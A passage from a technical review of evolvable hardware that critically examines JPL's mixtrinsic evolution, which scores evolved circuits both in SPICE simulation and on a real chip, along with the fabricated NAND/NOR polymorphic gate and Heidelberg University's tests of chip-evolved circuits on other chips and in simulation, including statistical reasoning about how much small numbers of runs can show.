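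The group was more cautious about other chips, stating its claim only as a likelihood. Its 1999 results show that circuits could transfer to other chips without agreeing with SPICE. The bell-curve circuits that evolved on the chip failed in SPICE, yet the group found its evolved circuits robust on other chips from the same lot. A simulator test would have counted against circuits that worked across those chips.

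A circuit that scores well both in SPICE and on the test chip can still fail on another chip. Suppose a circuit works only if its transistors start to conduct at between 0.68 and 0.73 volts. The SPICE model uses 0.70 and the test chip happens to have 0.71, so the circuit scores well in both, but it fails on a chip with 0.76. Every transistor model includes this voltage, so the circuit doesn't rely on anything outside the model. It fails because it tolerates too little variation in the voltage.

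A single model and a single chip sample that variation at only two points. Horrocks and Khalifa's average over process variations and Thompson's tests on several chips address it more directly. These methods can be combined, because the weighted sum can include as many chips and models as the experimenter can test. The simulator is particularly useful for selecting against circuits that depend on a physical effect the model leaves out, such as an unintended path for current, when that effect differs from chip to chip.

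### Flaws that both tests share

All of these rules compare two scores, so they can detect a flaw only if it lowers at least one of them. If the simulator and the chip apply the same incomplete test, a circuit can fail in the same way in both and still get the maximum score.

The OR gate that was slow to switch off is an example. An OR gate's output changes when its inputs go from 00 to any of the other three pairs, or back, which makes six transitions. The group's test included only one of them.

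Suppose the output of such a gate takes 100 milliseconds to fall, both in SPICE and on the chip, and the test never requires it to fall. The gate scores 1.0 in each setting, so its average, product and minimum are all 1.0, and its variance under complementary evaluation is zero. It is a perfect match by every measure the program has, so running more generations or changing w or P would make no difference.

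A better test solves this problem. By 2004 Stoica and colleagues were using a sequence of seven input pairs that returned to 00 after each of the other pairs, so it covered all six transitions to and from 00. If each pair lasts as long as before, the test takes 75 percent longer. The group had also found evolved gates that could not drive copies of themselves. Tests in simulation and on the chip both miss this weakness if neither connects a second gate.

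Testing circuits differently in simulation and on the chip, as in the bell-curve experiments, can expose some of these flaws. A circuit that responds too slowly would score well in a steady-state simulation and badly on a chip with a changing input, so a matching rule would penalize it for the difference. But a low chip score then no longer points to an error in the model, because the chip test may have been harder.

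## The AND-gate experiments of 2000

*Mixtrinsic Evolution* appears to contain the only direct test of the original method using SPICE and a real chip. Stoica and colleagues evolved the same logic gate in simulation alone, on the chip alone, and under each of the two mixing rules, then looked at how the resulting circuits behaved in both settings.

### The task and the runs

The AND gate had to fit in a single cell of the JPL array. Each high input level lasted 5 milliseconds, during which the instruments took 20 samples. The simulated traces run for 20 milliseconds, enough for four such periods, one for each pair of input values. A correct AND gate's output stays near zero for three periods and rises to a plateau in the one where both inputs are high.

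Every run had 30 candidates and lasted 30 generations.

| Scoring | Runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | About 20 | Of two circuits discussed, the one with the higher fitness failed on the chip and the other worked |
| Intrinsic | About 20 | The circuit shown worked on the chip and failed in SPICE |
| Combined, simple average | 5 | The best six circuits of the last generation responded similarly in both settings |
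| Complementary, P = 1/2 | 5 | The same |

These searches were short, with at most 900 different circuits scored per run, or about one in 18,600 of the cell's possible settings. The bell-curve runs on the chip had taken 20,000 to 30,000 measurements. Keymeulen and colleagues used 200 candidates and 60 generations to evolve their XNOR gate on two linked cells. Stoica's tutorial *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems* (2005) described populations of about 100 and runs of hundreds of generations as usual.

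If 900 tests were enough, acceptable AND gates must be fairly common among the cell's settings, or easy to reach by small improvements. That favours the mixtrinsic method, because averaging is safest when good portable circuits are easy to find. Evolving an AND gate in one cell therefore tests the method on an easy problem.

### What evolved in simulation alone

The two extrinsic circuits were the two best in a final generation. Both gave an acceptable AND response in SPICE. When the group loaded them onto the chip, the second-best circuit still worked, but the best did not.

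Stoica and colleagues pointed out that the "better" circuit in software was the worse one in hardware. Their fitness function rewarded a higher output voltage for a logical 1. Once the output is clearly high, extra voltage does little for the gate's logic but still raises its fitness, so selection can keep favouring circuits whose output SPICE overestimates. This may have happened here, but a single pair of circuits is not enough to distinguish it from chance. If one of the two is going to fail and fitness has no bearing on which, the fitter one will fail half the time.

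The two circuits also can't give a failure rate. They came from the same population, and Stoica and colleagues chose them to illustrate the portability problem. Even if the two had been picked at random from independent runs, one failure out of two would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. The roughly 20 extrinsic runs should have produced one best circuit each, and testing all of those on the chip would have given a usable estimate. The group did not report how many of them failed on the chip, or how many of the runs found a working gate in simulation.

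They were cautious about generalizing the result. In a footnote, they described themselves as "strongly biased" by their experience with one model and one kind of hardware. They also limited the point mainly to analog effects, and especially to circuits that do not use well-understood building blocks such as operational amplifiers.

### What evolved on the chip alone

The group showed one intrinsically evolved circuit, the best from a run. It produced a valid AND response on the chip but not in SPICE. Labels on the published plots appear to mark 3.2 volts on the chip's trace and 1.8 volts on the simulated one.

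This example adds a second kind of circuit to the bell-curve results of 1999, in which circuits evolved on the chip also failed in SPICE. A logic gate can tolerate some error because its output only has to be clearly high or clearly low, but the example shows that this tolerance is not always enough to make up for the differences between the model and the chip. Like the extrinsic pair, it shows that such failures occur, but not how often.

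### What evolved under both scores

The circuit from combined evaluation gave a valid AND response in both settings. Based on the plot labels, its high output appears to be 3.4 volts in SPICE and 3.2 volts on the chip. Complementary evaluation produced a slightly different circuit. Stoica and colleagues described its response as identical to the first circuit's and left out the plot to save space.

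They judged the responses by eye and called them "similar", without giving a number. The root-mean-square formula they used for fitness elsewhere would have supplied one. Suppose two traces of 80 samples each agree exactly except for the 20 samples on the plateau, where one stands at 3.4 volts and the other at 3.2. The difference between them is

√(20 × 0.2² / 80) = 0.1 volts

If the plateaus were at 3.2 and 1.8 volts, as the labels on the intrinsic circuit's plots may indicate, the same calculation would give 0.7 volts. A figure like this for every circuit would show how far apart the mixtrinsic and single-setting results were, and whether any circuit fell in between. Otherwise, "similar" could include small differences in voltage or timing that would matter when one gate drives another.

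Besides the circuits they illustrated, Stoica and colleagues tested the best six of the last generation both in simulation and on the chip, and found similar responses "in all experiments". The phrase cannot include the extrinsic and intrinsic runs, since circuits from those had failed. It probably refers to all ten mixtrinsic runs, although it could mean just one population for each rule.

The test was less demanding for combined evaluation than for complementary evaluation, because under combined evaluation the program had already scored every candidate in both settings. Testing the best six again largely repeated that scoring. Averaging the two scores could still have let a circuit with an excellent score in SPICE and a mediocre one on the chip rank near the top, but the test showed that none of the six was like this.

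Under complementary evaluation, each of the six circuits had been tested only in simulation or only on the chip in its last generation, so the check added the other test. If 10 of the 30 candidates had been copies of an exploit that worked only in SPICE, about five would have been simulated and scored highly, and several of those would probably have been among the best six. None were, which is evidence that no such exploit had spread widely by the thirtieth generation.

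### How much ten successful runs can show

A run counts as a failure if any of its best six circuits behaves differently in the two settings. The paper appears to report no failures for combined or complementary evaluation, in five runs each.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial produces no adverse events. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* sets out the exact calculation. For n independent runs without a failure, solving (1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate π:

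π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45 percent, so each mixing rule could fail in nearly half of all runs on this task and still have a 5 percent chance of passing all five. Pooling the ten runs lowers the bound to 26 percent, but this assumes that the two rules fail equally often, which may not be true because they select differently. If the group had checked only one population for each rule, the pooled bound would be 78 percent.

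Bringing the bound below 10 percent would have taken 29 runs without a failure, and bringing it below 5 percent would have taken 59. More runs should have been practical. At 20 milliseconds per candidate, the 900 chip tests in a combined run needed 18 seconds of input signal, plus the time to configure the chip and move data. SPICE had to simulate the same 900 circuits. The Caltech supercomputer had handled 57 larger circuits a second in other work, although an analysis that follows the output over time may have been slower.

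#### Six circuits from one population

The 60 circuits, six from each of ten runs, were not independent. If they had been, the upper bound on the failure rate per circuit would have been just under 5 percent, which would have been strong evidence.

The best circuits in a late generation are usually close relatives, and the best six could include identical copies. Keymeulen and colleagues called the other circuits in the final population of their XNOR run "mutants" of the best one. If the best circuit is portable, a relative that differs in a switch with little effect on the output will probably be portable too.

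Relatives add some information, because closely related circuits can react differently when the hardware changes. In the XNOR experiment, other members of the population responded better than the best circuit under two of the faults that disabled it.

Statisticians allow for this with a correlation ρ between members of the same group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With groups of six, N circuits carry about as much information as N / (1 + 5ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.8, for example, the 30 circuits from five runs would count as about six independent ones, only one more than if each run were treated as a single observation. The upper bound would then be 39 percent.

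#### The missing comparison

A low failure rate under mixtrinsic evolution shows that the method helps only if runs without it fail more often. One of the two extrinsic circuits worked on the chip, so simulation alone could produce a portable AND gate. If 80 percent of extrinsic runs produced a portable gate, the chance of five successes in a row would be 33 percent. If only 50 percent did, the chance would be 3 percent.

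If the group had tested the best circuit from each of 20 extrinsic runs and compared the results with five successful combined runs, Fisher's exact test would give the probability that chance alone put every failure in the extrinsic group. That probability is 5.7 percent with 10 extrinsic failures and 3.8 percent with 11, so the comparison would pass the usual 5 percent threshold only if more than half of the extrinsic circuits had failed. Seven extrinsic failures would be enough if the comparison were with all ten mixtrinsic runs.

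The paper compares every top circuit from the mixtrinsic runs with three selected examples from the other runs. The unequal numbers of runs are not a serious flaw in themselves, because twenty extrinsic runs would have made a good baseline if the group had reported how many of them failed.

In the abstract, Stoica and colleagues wrote that the experiments "demonstrate the efficiency" of mixtrinsic evolution in solving the portability problem. Later in the paper they called the results "only empirical evidence" and relied partly on the argument that selection pressure should favour circuits that respond similarly in simulation and on the chip. Ten runs without a reported failure are consistent with that argument, but the sample is small and the size of the improvement remains unknown.

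### Tests the final circuits did not face

The final check used the same settings that had supplied the scores, and the group reported no change to the inputs. The check therefore shows that evolution had found circuits that passed the scoring test both in simulation and on the chip. A different test would be needed to show that the circuits are portable to conditions that played no part in selection.

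Stoica and colleagues did not report testing the AND gates on a chip that had not been used to evolve them. This would have been the obvious test, since they had already moved evolved circuits between chips in 1999.

Changing the input sequence would have required no extra equipment. A single pass through the four input pairs includes 11 only once, so it can cover at most two of the six transitions that change an AND gate's output. Stoica and colleagues later used an AND gate to illustrate the same weakness, which they had found in their test of an OR gate. A gate may respond well to 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order but be too slow when 11 directly follows 00.

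They also described an AND gate from another early experiment, in which evolution had connected the inputs to the sources and drains of transistors. The gate's output was acceptable when it drove a fixed capacitor, but the output voltage deteriorated when the gate drove a copy of itself. The group did not report testing the mixtrinsic gates this way.

The short test could also hide slow changes. In the 2005 tutorial, Stoica showed a chip's response that degraded over about a second. An output drifting at that speed would look almost steady during a 20-millisecond test. Stoica had observed that evolution usually eliminates such temporary solutions after some generations, which makes the problem less likely. Running the final circuits more slowly would have shown whether their outputs drifted.

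A change in temperature can also stop an AND gate from responding correctly. Stoica reported that the output of one gate, evolved on a chip at 27°C, deteriorated at 240°C. The output of another, evolved at 240°C, deteriorated as the gate cooled. These results show that a large change in conditions can disrupt even a circuit as simple as an AND gate. Neither gate came from mixtrinsic evolution, however, so the gates of 2000 might have behaved differently.

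### Rewarding circuits that disagree

In the same paper, Stoica and colleagues proposed mismatching evolution, which they also called divergent. It rewards circuits that work either in simulation or on the chip but not both, whereas matching evolution rewards circuits that work in both. An experimenter could use mismatching evolution to find circuits that exploit physical effects missing from the model.

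The group tried it with combined evaluation, merging the two scores in one of two ways:

F = f_chip / f_sim

F = f_chip + 1 / f_sim

In both formulas, fitness rises with the chip score and falls with the simulated score. But they can rank circuits very differently, as these made-up scores show:

| Illustrative circuit | f_chip | f_sim | Ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works only on the chip | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
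| Works in both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fails in both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Fails in both, worse in SPICE | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 100.1 |

If scores never fall below 0.2, the chip-only circuit ranks first under either formula. The ratio gives the same score to a circuit that works both in SPICE and on the chip as to one that fails in both, because it measures only disagreement. The sum ranks the circuit that fails in both far above the one that works in both, so early in a run selection may favour failure in SPICE before it does much to improve performance on the chip.

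Both formulas fail when simulated scores can approach zero. The circuit in the last row hardly works anywhere, yet it easily beats the intended winner, and a simulated score of exactly zero would make the fitness undefined. Subtracting the simulated score from the chip score avoids both problems. The four circuits would then score 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.09, so the chip-only circuit would clearly win. Another solution is to add a small constant to the simulated score before dividing. Stoica and colleagues did not report the scale of their scores, so it is unclear whether they needed either fix.

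Their experiments were still under way when they wrote the paper. In preliminary runs, the resulting circuits produced the expected output on the chip but a poor one in SPICE. They did not report the number of runs or show any of the circuits.

The result is unsurprising, because circuits that worked only on the chip had already appeared in ordinary intrinsic evolution, without any reward for failing in simulation. To show that mismatching added something, the group would have had to compare how often the two methods produced such circuits. The circuits could still be useful to someone improving the simulator, since each would be a test case in which the model is wrong about something that matters. Swapping the two scores in the ratio would search for the opposite error, circuits that work in SPICE but fail on the chip.

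Mismatching runs could also have strengthened the case for matching. Ten successful matching runs are weak evidence if the search was unlikely to find an exploit anyway. If mismatching runs had reliably evolved chip-only AND gates in the same cell, with the same 30 candidates and 30 generations, they would have shown that the matching runs could have found exploits too. The absence of exploits from the final matching populations would then be better evidence that selection had removed them.

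## The extension to several software models and the fabricated gate

The original form of mixtrinsic evolution needs a chip that can take on the wiring of every candidate, so the search is limited to circuits that the chip's switches allow. By 2003 the JPL group was also evolving circuits with unrestricted wiring and sending them to be manufactured as permanent chips. These circuits could not be tested in hardware until they had been manufactured, so the group replaced the chip in the mixture with a second piece of software.

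Stoica and colleagues credited this step to *Development of consistent equivalent models by mixed-mode search*, which Guo, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen presented in February 2003 at a conference on modelling and simulation. The extended method could mix models of different resolution, or models of different fabrication processes. Stoica and colleagues' own 2004 paper also applied the word "mixtrinsic" to one model run through different kinds of analysis, and to one model tested at different temperatures and supply voltages. Combined and complementary evaluation work as before.

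A mixture made only of software is easier to run because it needs no instruments and each simulation can start without charge left over from the previous candidate. But it includes no test on real silicon. If none of the models includes a certain leakage path, a circuit that the leak would ruin gets a perfect score on all of them. Models of the same process may also be based on the same measurements and so share their errors.

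The wider meaning of "mixtrinsic" would also include methods older than the word, such as Horrocks and Khalifa's averaging over process variations in 1996. Stoica and colleagues cited that work to explain combined evaluation.

### Gates that passed too narrow a test

Stoica and colleagues had observed that evolved circuits, both their own and other people's, did not normally work outside the model and the narrow conditions in which they had evolved. They illustrated this with three logic gates.

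By their account, the OR gate that was slow to switch off came from work on polymorphic gates, whose logic function changes with temperature, supply voltage or a control signal. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen introduced these gates in 2001 in *Polymorphic Electronics* and acknowledged there that one of them was slow. They had scored it on its output levels but not on its speed, and "evolution will not volunteer a solution" to a requirement that nobody has specified.

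The group's seven-pair remedy, which keeps returning to 00, works for OR and NOR gates. For an AND or NAND gate, the sequence must keep returning to 11. Neither version covers changes that should leave the output unchanged, such as 01 to 10, even though a gate may briefly produce a false pulse during them. There are 12 possible changes among the four input pairs, and the shortest sequence that contains them all has 13 pairs, so covering every change would take nearly twice as long.

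False pulses do occur in evolved circuits. In *REPOMO32*, Sekanina, Ruzicka and colleagues at Brno University of Technology evolved two circuits on their own chip. Both met the specification perfectly, but when the team measured the outputs, one circuit produced noticeably more false pulses than the other, a difference their scoring procedure could not have detected.

The AND gate could not drive a copy of itself because its inputs, on the sources and drains of transistors, drew a steady current. Suppose the AND gate's output has an internal resistance of 10 kilohms and should reach 1.6 volts. A capacitor draws no current once it has charged, so the output gets to the full 1.6 volts. If the next circuit's input behaves like a 30-kilohm path to ground, the output reaches only

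1.6 × 30 / (10 + 30) = 1.2 volts

and the next circuit starts from a weaker signal. Stoica and colleagues proposed two cures. One was to attach a copy of each candidate to its own output during the test. The other was to allow inputs to connect only to gate terminals, which rules the fault out before any simulation. In their experiments this restriction cut the time needed to evolve gates that could drive one another by almost a factor of ten.

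Neither of these failures really requires a mixture, because a single simulation can include a longer input sequence and a realistic load. The third gate, a NAND, is a better argument for using a mixture.

### Short and long timescales

The NAND gate, which relied on stored charge, worked in a simulation lasting about 10 microseconds and failed in one lasting about 100 seconds. But testing only at the slow timescale produces slow gates. Stoica and colleagues therefore recommended testing at both timescales, and called this an example of mixtrinsic evolution in which the model stays the same and the type of analysis changes.

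Using two simulations instead of one saves computing time. SPICE advances through time in steps. If it follows a gate for 10 microseconds in 1,000 steps, each step lasts 10 nanoseconds. A second run can cover 100 seconds in another 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second each. A single run that covered the 100 seconds in 10-nanosecond steps would need 10 billion of them. The real gap is smaller because SPICE can lengthen its steps while little is happening, but a long simulation with fine steps still takes a lot of computing time.

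The group nevertheless described a single longer simulation as one way to handle the problem, with steps short enough to judge the gate's speed. How long it has to be depends on how slowly charge leaks away. A node that starts at 3.3 volts and keeps a transistor on until it falls to 0.7 volts lasts for

ln(3.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.55

time constants. If the inputs hold still for 1.5 seconds, the test exposes the fault only when the time constant is below about one second. A gate that holds its charge for a minute would pass.

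### Fast and detailed transistor models

A transistor model is a set of equations that gives the current through a transistor for any combination of voltages. JPL had two models for its 0.5-micrometre Hewlett-Packard process. The manufacturer supplied a detailed one from the BSIM family, an industry standard. The group also used an older, simpler and faster model, known in SPICE as level three.

Stoica and colleagues suggested scoring most of a population with the simple model and the rest with the detailed one. In some of its work, the group went further and scored every candidate with the simple model. It then simulated all the successful circuits again with the detailed model, including its versions for unusually fast and unusually slow transistors. For logic gates, the simple model agreed well enough with measurements on silicon. The group expected it to be inadequate for circuits at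 the limits of performance, such as those running at very high frequencies.

They did not report how many circuits failed the second check. Žaloudek and Sekanina counted such failures in *Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*, using a much cruder fast model. Their simulator ignored exact voltages and tracked only six signal states, such as "strong 1" and "weak 0". On one problem it was about 209 times as fast as SPICE. They used it to score every candidate and checked only the finished designs in SPICE.

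| Target circuit | Most transistors allowed | Runs | Solved in the fast simulator | Also correct in SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND/NOR with a control input | 10 | 100 | 100% | 33% |
| Two-way multiplexer | 15 | 100 | 100% | 49% |
| Two-way multiplexer | 8 | 100 | 95% | 19% |
| One-bit adder | 30 | 20 | 85% | 20% |
| One-bit adder | 25 | 20 | 40% | 5% |
| One-bit adder | 23 | 20 | 10% | 0% |
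| One-bit adder | 21 | 20 | 5% | 0% |

Most of the faulty NAND/NOR circuits differed from the SPICE result for only one of the eight input combinations. These circuits made up 55 percent of all runs. The same table shows that the pass rate falls for both the multiplexer and the adder as fewer transistors are allowed.

These figures make the danger of a simple model plain, yet they do not favour mixing. If a third of fast runs give a working NAND/NOR gate, an engineer needs three runs on average to get one. Suppose instead that a single run sends one candidate in every hundred to SPICE. At a speed ratio of 209, its cost rises to

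0.99 + 0.01 × 209 ≈ 3.1

times that of a fast run. So even this thin mixture costs as much as the three fast runs, and with so few SPICE tests it would put little pressure on circuits that exploit the fast model.

Checking circuits in the detailed model only at the end of a search is of little use when almost none pass. None of the 23- and 21-transistor adders worked in SPICE, although only three reached that test, too few to show that a working one couldn't be found. In such cases, the search may need guidance from the detailed model before the end. JPL's two models were probably much closer in speed and accuracy, so a mixture would have added less computing time there and also been less necessary.

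### Nominal and extreme conditions

The same choice arises with temperature and supply voltage. Stoica and colleagues described a range of options, from testing every candidate under all conditions to testing all candidates at nominal values and only the final circuits at the extremes. They had mostly used the second option. Most of the resulting circuits worked with the supply voltage 10 percent above or below its nominal value and at temperatures from −20 to 200°C.

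They called this convenient and left open whether it was fastest. A rough calculation suggests it was a good choice. A run of 40 candidates for 400 generations needs 16,000 simulations at nominal conditions, or 80,000 if each candidate is also tested at the four combinations of high and low supply voltage and temperature. If a fraction r of nominal runs yields a robust circuit, finding one takes 16,000 / r simulations on average, plus a handful of final checks. This is less than 80,000 whenever r is above one fifth, even if every fully tested run succeeds, and "most" implies that r was above one half.

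The sum would change for circuits that have to work over a wider range or that depend more on their exact operating point. A gate whose function is meant to change with the supply voltage might seem to be such a circuit, and JPL chose to have this gate manufactured.

### The NAND/NOR gate in silicon

The gate has two inputs and one output. It acts as a NAND gate with a supply of 3.3 volts and as a NOR gate with 1.8 volts. Both functions give a high output for inputs 00 and a low output for 11. They differ for 01 and 10, where NAND is high and NOR is low, so changing the supply voltage has to reverse the output for only those two input pairs.

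Ruzicka, Sekanina and Prokop report in *Physical Demonstration of Polymorphic Self-checking Circuits* that a logical 1 is 1.8 volts in both modes, which suggests how the supply could alter the logic. A P-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is well below its source voltage. If the source is on a 1.8-volt supply and the gate receives a 1.8-volt input, the two voltages are equal and the transistor is off. If the supply rises to 3.3 volts, the same input is 1.5 volts below the source, which is normally enough to turn the transistor on.

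In their entry for a 2004 award, Stoica and colleagues wrote that no conventional design switched between logic functions in this way. They proposed the gate for programmable logic cells and for spare gates for correcting design errors. They counted six transistors in it, fewer than the 14 that Žaloudek and Sekanina counted for a conventional NAND, a conventional NOR and a multiplexer to choose between them. Tech Briefs, NASA's magazine of new technology, published a schematic of the gate in 2005 that has ten labelled transistors. It may show another version, because *Silicon validation of evolution-designed circuits* (Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, 2003) reported several evolved and fabricated circuits.

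#### How JPL evolved it

Each of the gate's genes described one transistor's type, width, length and connection points, rather than switches in a fixed array. Stoica and colleagues started with circuits of three or four components and let them grow to as many as 30. When the program found a floating node, it attached a new component there. This addressed one cause of the earlier trouble with floating gates, although a new component does not always provide a path that sets the node's voltage. Most experiments used populations of 40 and ran for 400 generations.

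The program simulated each candidate for 1.5 seconds, with a load of 40 picofarads on the output. It tested all the input changes that should switch the output in either mode. Inputs could connect only to transistor gates. The program used the same nominal temperature and supply voltages for every candidate, and the same simplified model of the Hewlett-Packard process.

Only the final circuit was tested under harder conditions. It worked in simulation with the detailed BSIM model and with a model of another 0.5-micrometre process, and it could drive a copy of itself. It also passed JPL's checks at −20 and 200°C and with the supply voltage 10 percent either side of nominal (1.62 to 1.98 volts for NOR and 2.97 to 3.63 volts for NAND). Tech Briefs described its behaviour between the two nominal voltages as intermediate between NOR and NAND, with less tolerance of electrical noise.

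The gate was also faster than specified. JPL had evolved it for signals at 1 kilohertz, but it worked at 1 megahertz with a load of 1 picofarad, about the load of four similar gates. Switching time is roughly proportional to load, so the lighter load accounts for a factor of about 40 in this thousandfold increase. The remaining factor of 25 must have been spare speed in the design.

#### What the measurements covered

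JPL had the gate made in the 0.5-micrometre process. Stoica and colleagues published its measured response to one sequence of the four input pairs, and wrote that further measurements with all the input sequences agreed very well with simulation. They did not quantify the agreement or report how many copies of the chip they tested.

The checks at extreme temperatures and supply voltages appear to have been simulations. Tech Briefs listed temperature and supply voltage among the parameters the group varied in software, and separately reported that the manufactured circuit worked "substantially as intended". The silicon result therefore confirms the gate's logic under ordinary conditions, while its behaviour at 200°C remains a prediction of the model.

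According to Tech Briefs, the gate's peak current was also about ten times that of a conventional NOR gate, so it would waste more energy each time its output changed. Tech Briefs suggested that better transistor sizes could reduce this. Ruzicka and colleagues complained that the 2004 paper had not characterised the gate's power consumption, maximum frequency or logic gain. They also knew of no published circuit that used it.

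For comparison, they made a NAND/NOR gate in a 0.7-micrometre process and measured the supply voltage at which its function changed. It was a stable NOR gate below 3.7 volts and a stable NAND gate above 3.9. JPL's 2004 paper contains no such figures for the evolved gate, so a designer could not tell from it how far the supply could drift before the logic failed.

### Whether mixed scoring helped

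Stoica and colleagues presented the gate at the end of a paper about six techniques for evolving manufacturable circuits. They stated which of the six they had used for it, so the working chip is evidence only for those techniques.

| Technique | Use for the NAND/NOR gate |
|---|---|
| Test every input change that should switch the output | On every candidate |
| Load the gate with a copy of itself | On the final circuit only |
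| Connect inputs only to transistor gates | On every candidate |
| Test at short and long timescales | One 1.5-second simulation of every candidate |
| Mix fast and detailed models | Not used; detailed model on the final circuit only |
| Mix nominal and extreme conditions | Not used; extremes on the final circuit only |

Only the timescale test could make the gate a product of mixtrinsic evolution, since the group had used that word for testing at two timescales. But this test used one simulation with one model, and there was no second score to merge or alternate with the first. Calling this test mixtrinsic would extend the term to any sufficiently long test.

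The chip showed that an unconventional arrangement of transistors, evolved without human design, could work when manufactured, which had been in doubt. Sekanina and colleagues also called it the first fabricated polymorphic gate. But JPL did not manufacture comparison gates evolved without its techniques, so we cannot tell from the result which techniques mattered. There is also no success rate, as the 2003 paper mentions several fabricated circuits and the 2004 paper describes one.

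If anything, the gate is mild evidence that mixing models was unnecessary for this task. Candidates were scored only on a simplified model, and the resulting circuit behaved consistently in that model, the detailed model and silicon. A slow logic gate tolerates inaccuracies in the model, as the group's warning about high frequencies implies.

Other polymorphic gates may have been more sensitive to the fabrication process. Ruzicka's *New Polymorphic NAND/XOR Gate* listed six published designs, nearly all from JPL, of which only the NAND/NOR gate had been manufactured. Some of the six gave unsatisfactory results in simulation, though Ruzicka did not say which. He thought one reason might be that many of the designs depended strongly on a particular process and its transistor parameters. Scoring candidates on models of several processes, as Guo and colleagues had proposed, would select against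 this dependence, but the NAND/NOR gate was tried on a second process only after evolution had finished.

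## Transfer tests on circuits evolved only on a chip

JPL never counted how often circuits evolved purely on a chip failed elsewhere, so its mixtrinsic results have no baseline. The nearest substitute is work done between 2002 and 2006 at Heidelberg University's Kirchhoff Institute for Physics. A group there evolved more than a thousand circuits on its own transistor array, scoring them only by measurements on the chip, then tested many of them on other copies of the chip and in SPICE.

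### The Heidelberg array

The Heidelberg array has 256 programmable transistors in a 16-by-16 grid, with N-type and P-type alternating in a checkerboard pattern. Software can set each transistor's width to any whole number of micrometres from 1 to 15 and its length to one of five values. Each terminal can connect to one of the four sides of its cell, the 5-volt supply or ground. Six more switches in each cell join its sides to one another, so signals can pass through to neighbouring cells.

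Each transistor has 24 bits of memory for these settings, as many as JPL used for its first cell of eight transistors. JPL's bits only opened and closed switches, so evolution there could not change a transistor's size.

The wiring is the array's weak point. Cells connect directly only to their neighbours, and a longer connection passes through at least one extra switch per cell. Each closed switch has a resistance of about 330 ohms. Even a human design for a seven-transistor circuit can need a block of 36 cells. An evolved circuit therefore contains many small resistances that a permanent chip with the same transistors would not have.

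### Thirteen tests for each evolved gate

*Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits* (Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel, 2002) reports 90 runs for each of five logic gates (NAND, NOR, AND, OR and XOR). Each run used 25 cells in one corner of the array, a population of 50 and 5,000 generations. The system measured about 118 circuits a second, so a run took around 35 minutes.

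The program scored each circuit at 512 pairs of input voltages. Inputs below 2 volts counted as low and inputs above 3 volts as high, and the output had to be 0 or 5 volts. In the first 30 runs for each gate, the program held one input at each of eight voltages in turn while raising the other through 64 values. In the next 30 runs, it applied the 64 values in random order. In the last 30, it also chose at random, before each test, which input to hold.

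The group then collected 13 error figures for the best circuit from each run. The first was its score from the final generation. Six more came from tests on the same chip. The group swept one input upwards, swept it downwards and set it at random, then repeated these three tests with the inputs swapped. The last six figures came from repeating all six tests on a second chip, which had its own interface card and computer. To pass, a circuit needed a root-mean-square error below 140 millivolts in all 13. Langeheine and colleagues called this limit somewhat arbitrary, but imperfect calibration could cause errors of around 100 millivolts, so a much stricter limit would have rejected good circuits.

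No XOR gate passed, because even the best of the 90 had an error of 470 millivolts on the chip where it evolved. For the other four gates, the group plotted the number of passes on a bar chart with a scale marked up to eight, so fewer than ten of the 30 runs passed for any gate under any one input order.

That yield is low, but it isn't a transfer rate, because a run that never found a good gate fails the first of the 13 tests, before anyone moves the circuit. A transfer rate would count only the circuits that scored under 140 millivolts during evolution, and the group did not report one.

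#### The order of the inputs

For the NOR gate, the group averaged the errors of all 30 circuits evolved under each input order. The circuits evolved with an upward sweep did well, on average, only when tested with an upward sweep. Under the other conditions, their errors were so large that most must have been useless. They relied on the order of the test voltages as well as the voltages themselves.

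With an upward sweep, a circuit could produce the right output without responding properly to the input, because the correct output always changes at the same point in the sweep. Each voltage lasted less than 15 microseconds, so the swept input went from low to high about half a millisecond after the sweep began. A circuit could time that delay, for example with a charge that leaks away.

Random order with the same input always held gave better results, although the circuits still did best with the inputs in their original roles. When the program also swapped the roles at random, the average error was almost the same in all 12 later tests. Six of those tests were on the second chip, so changing the chip made little difference for these NOR gates.

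The best NAND gate came from one of the upward-sweep runs, with an error of 37 millivolts when tested again with an upward sweep. But the averages show how much a change of scoring can achieve without a simulator. Randomising the inputs removed an exploit that scoring in SPICE with the same sweep might not have exposed.

### Evolving circuits without loose ends

The Heidelberg group had no simple explanation of how its best NOR gate worked, and wanted to analyse such circuits in SPICE. Ordinary mutation made this difficult because it connected and disconnected terminals at random, leaving many of them floating. A simulation then had to include all the chip's configuration circuitry, so it could take a day for a large circuit.

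In 2004, Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, in *New Genetic Operators to Facilitate Understanding of Evolved Transistor Circuits*, introduced the "Turtle" algorithm, which changes how mutation and crossover build circuits. The name comes from turtle graphics, in which a cursor draws as it moves. A mutation works like this:

1. The program picks a random point on the edge of a cell and connects it to another edge or to a transistor terminal.
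2. If the new wire has a loose end, the program continues from there.
3. If the wire reaches a transistor, the program also connects the transistor's other two terminals.
4. It stops when every new wire ends at a point that already has another connection.

The program can also erase wires in this way, following each cut until no loose end remains. Crossover copies a rectangular block of cells from one circuit into another. This breaks wires along the block's edges, which the program then repairs with the mutation procedure.

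The group ran this algorithm and its older one 30 times each on AND, OR and XOR gates and on comparators, circuits that indicate which of two input voltages is higher. The best circuits from the two algorithms performed about equally well on the chip, but those from the Turtle algorithm used about 70 percent fewer transistors on average.

The group then exported the Turtle circuits to SPICE, using basic transistor models and an average resistance for each closed switch. All the gates had larger errors than on the chip. About 30 percent of the gates and two of the 30 comparators did not work at all. The best AND gate matched its chip measurements almost perfectly, and the best comparator worked with roughly half its original gain.

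The older algorithm's circuits did not go through the same test because their floating terminals made it impractical. The experiment therefore shows that many Turtle circuits could work in SPICE, but it does not show how much the restriction raised that number.

### Trefzer's larger tests

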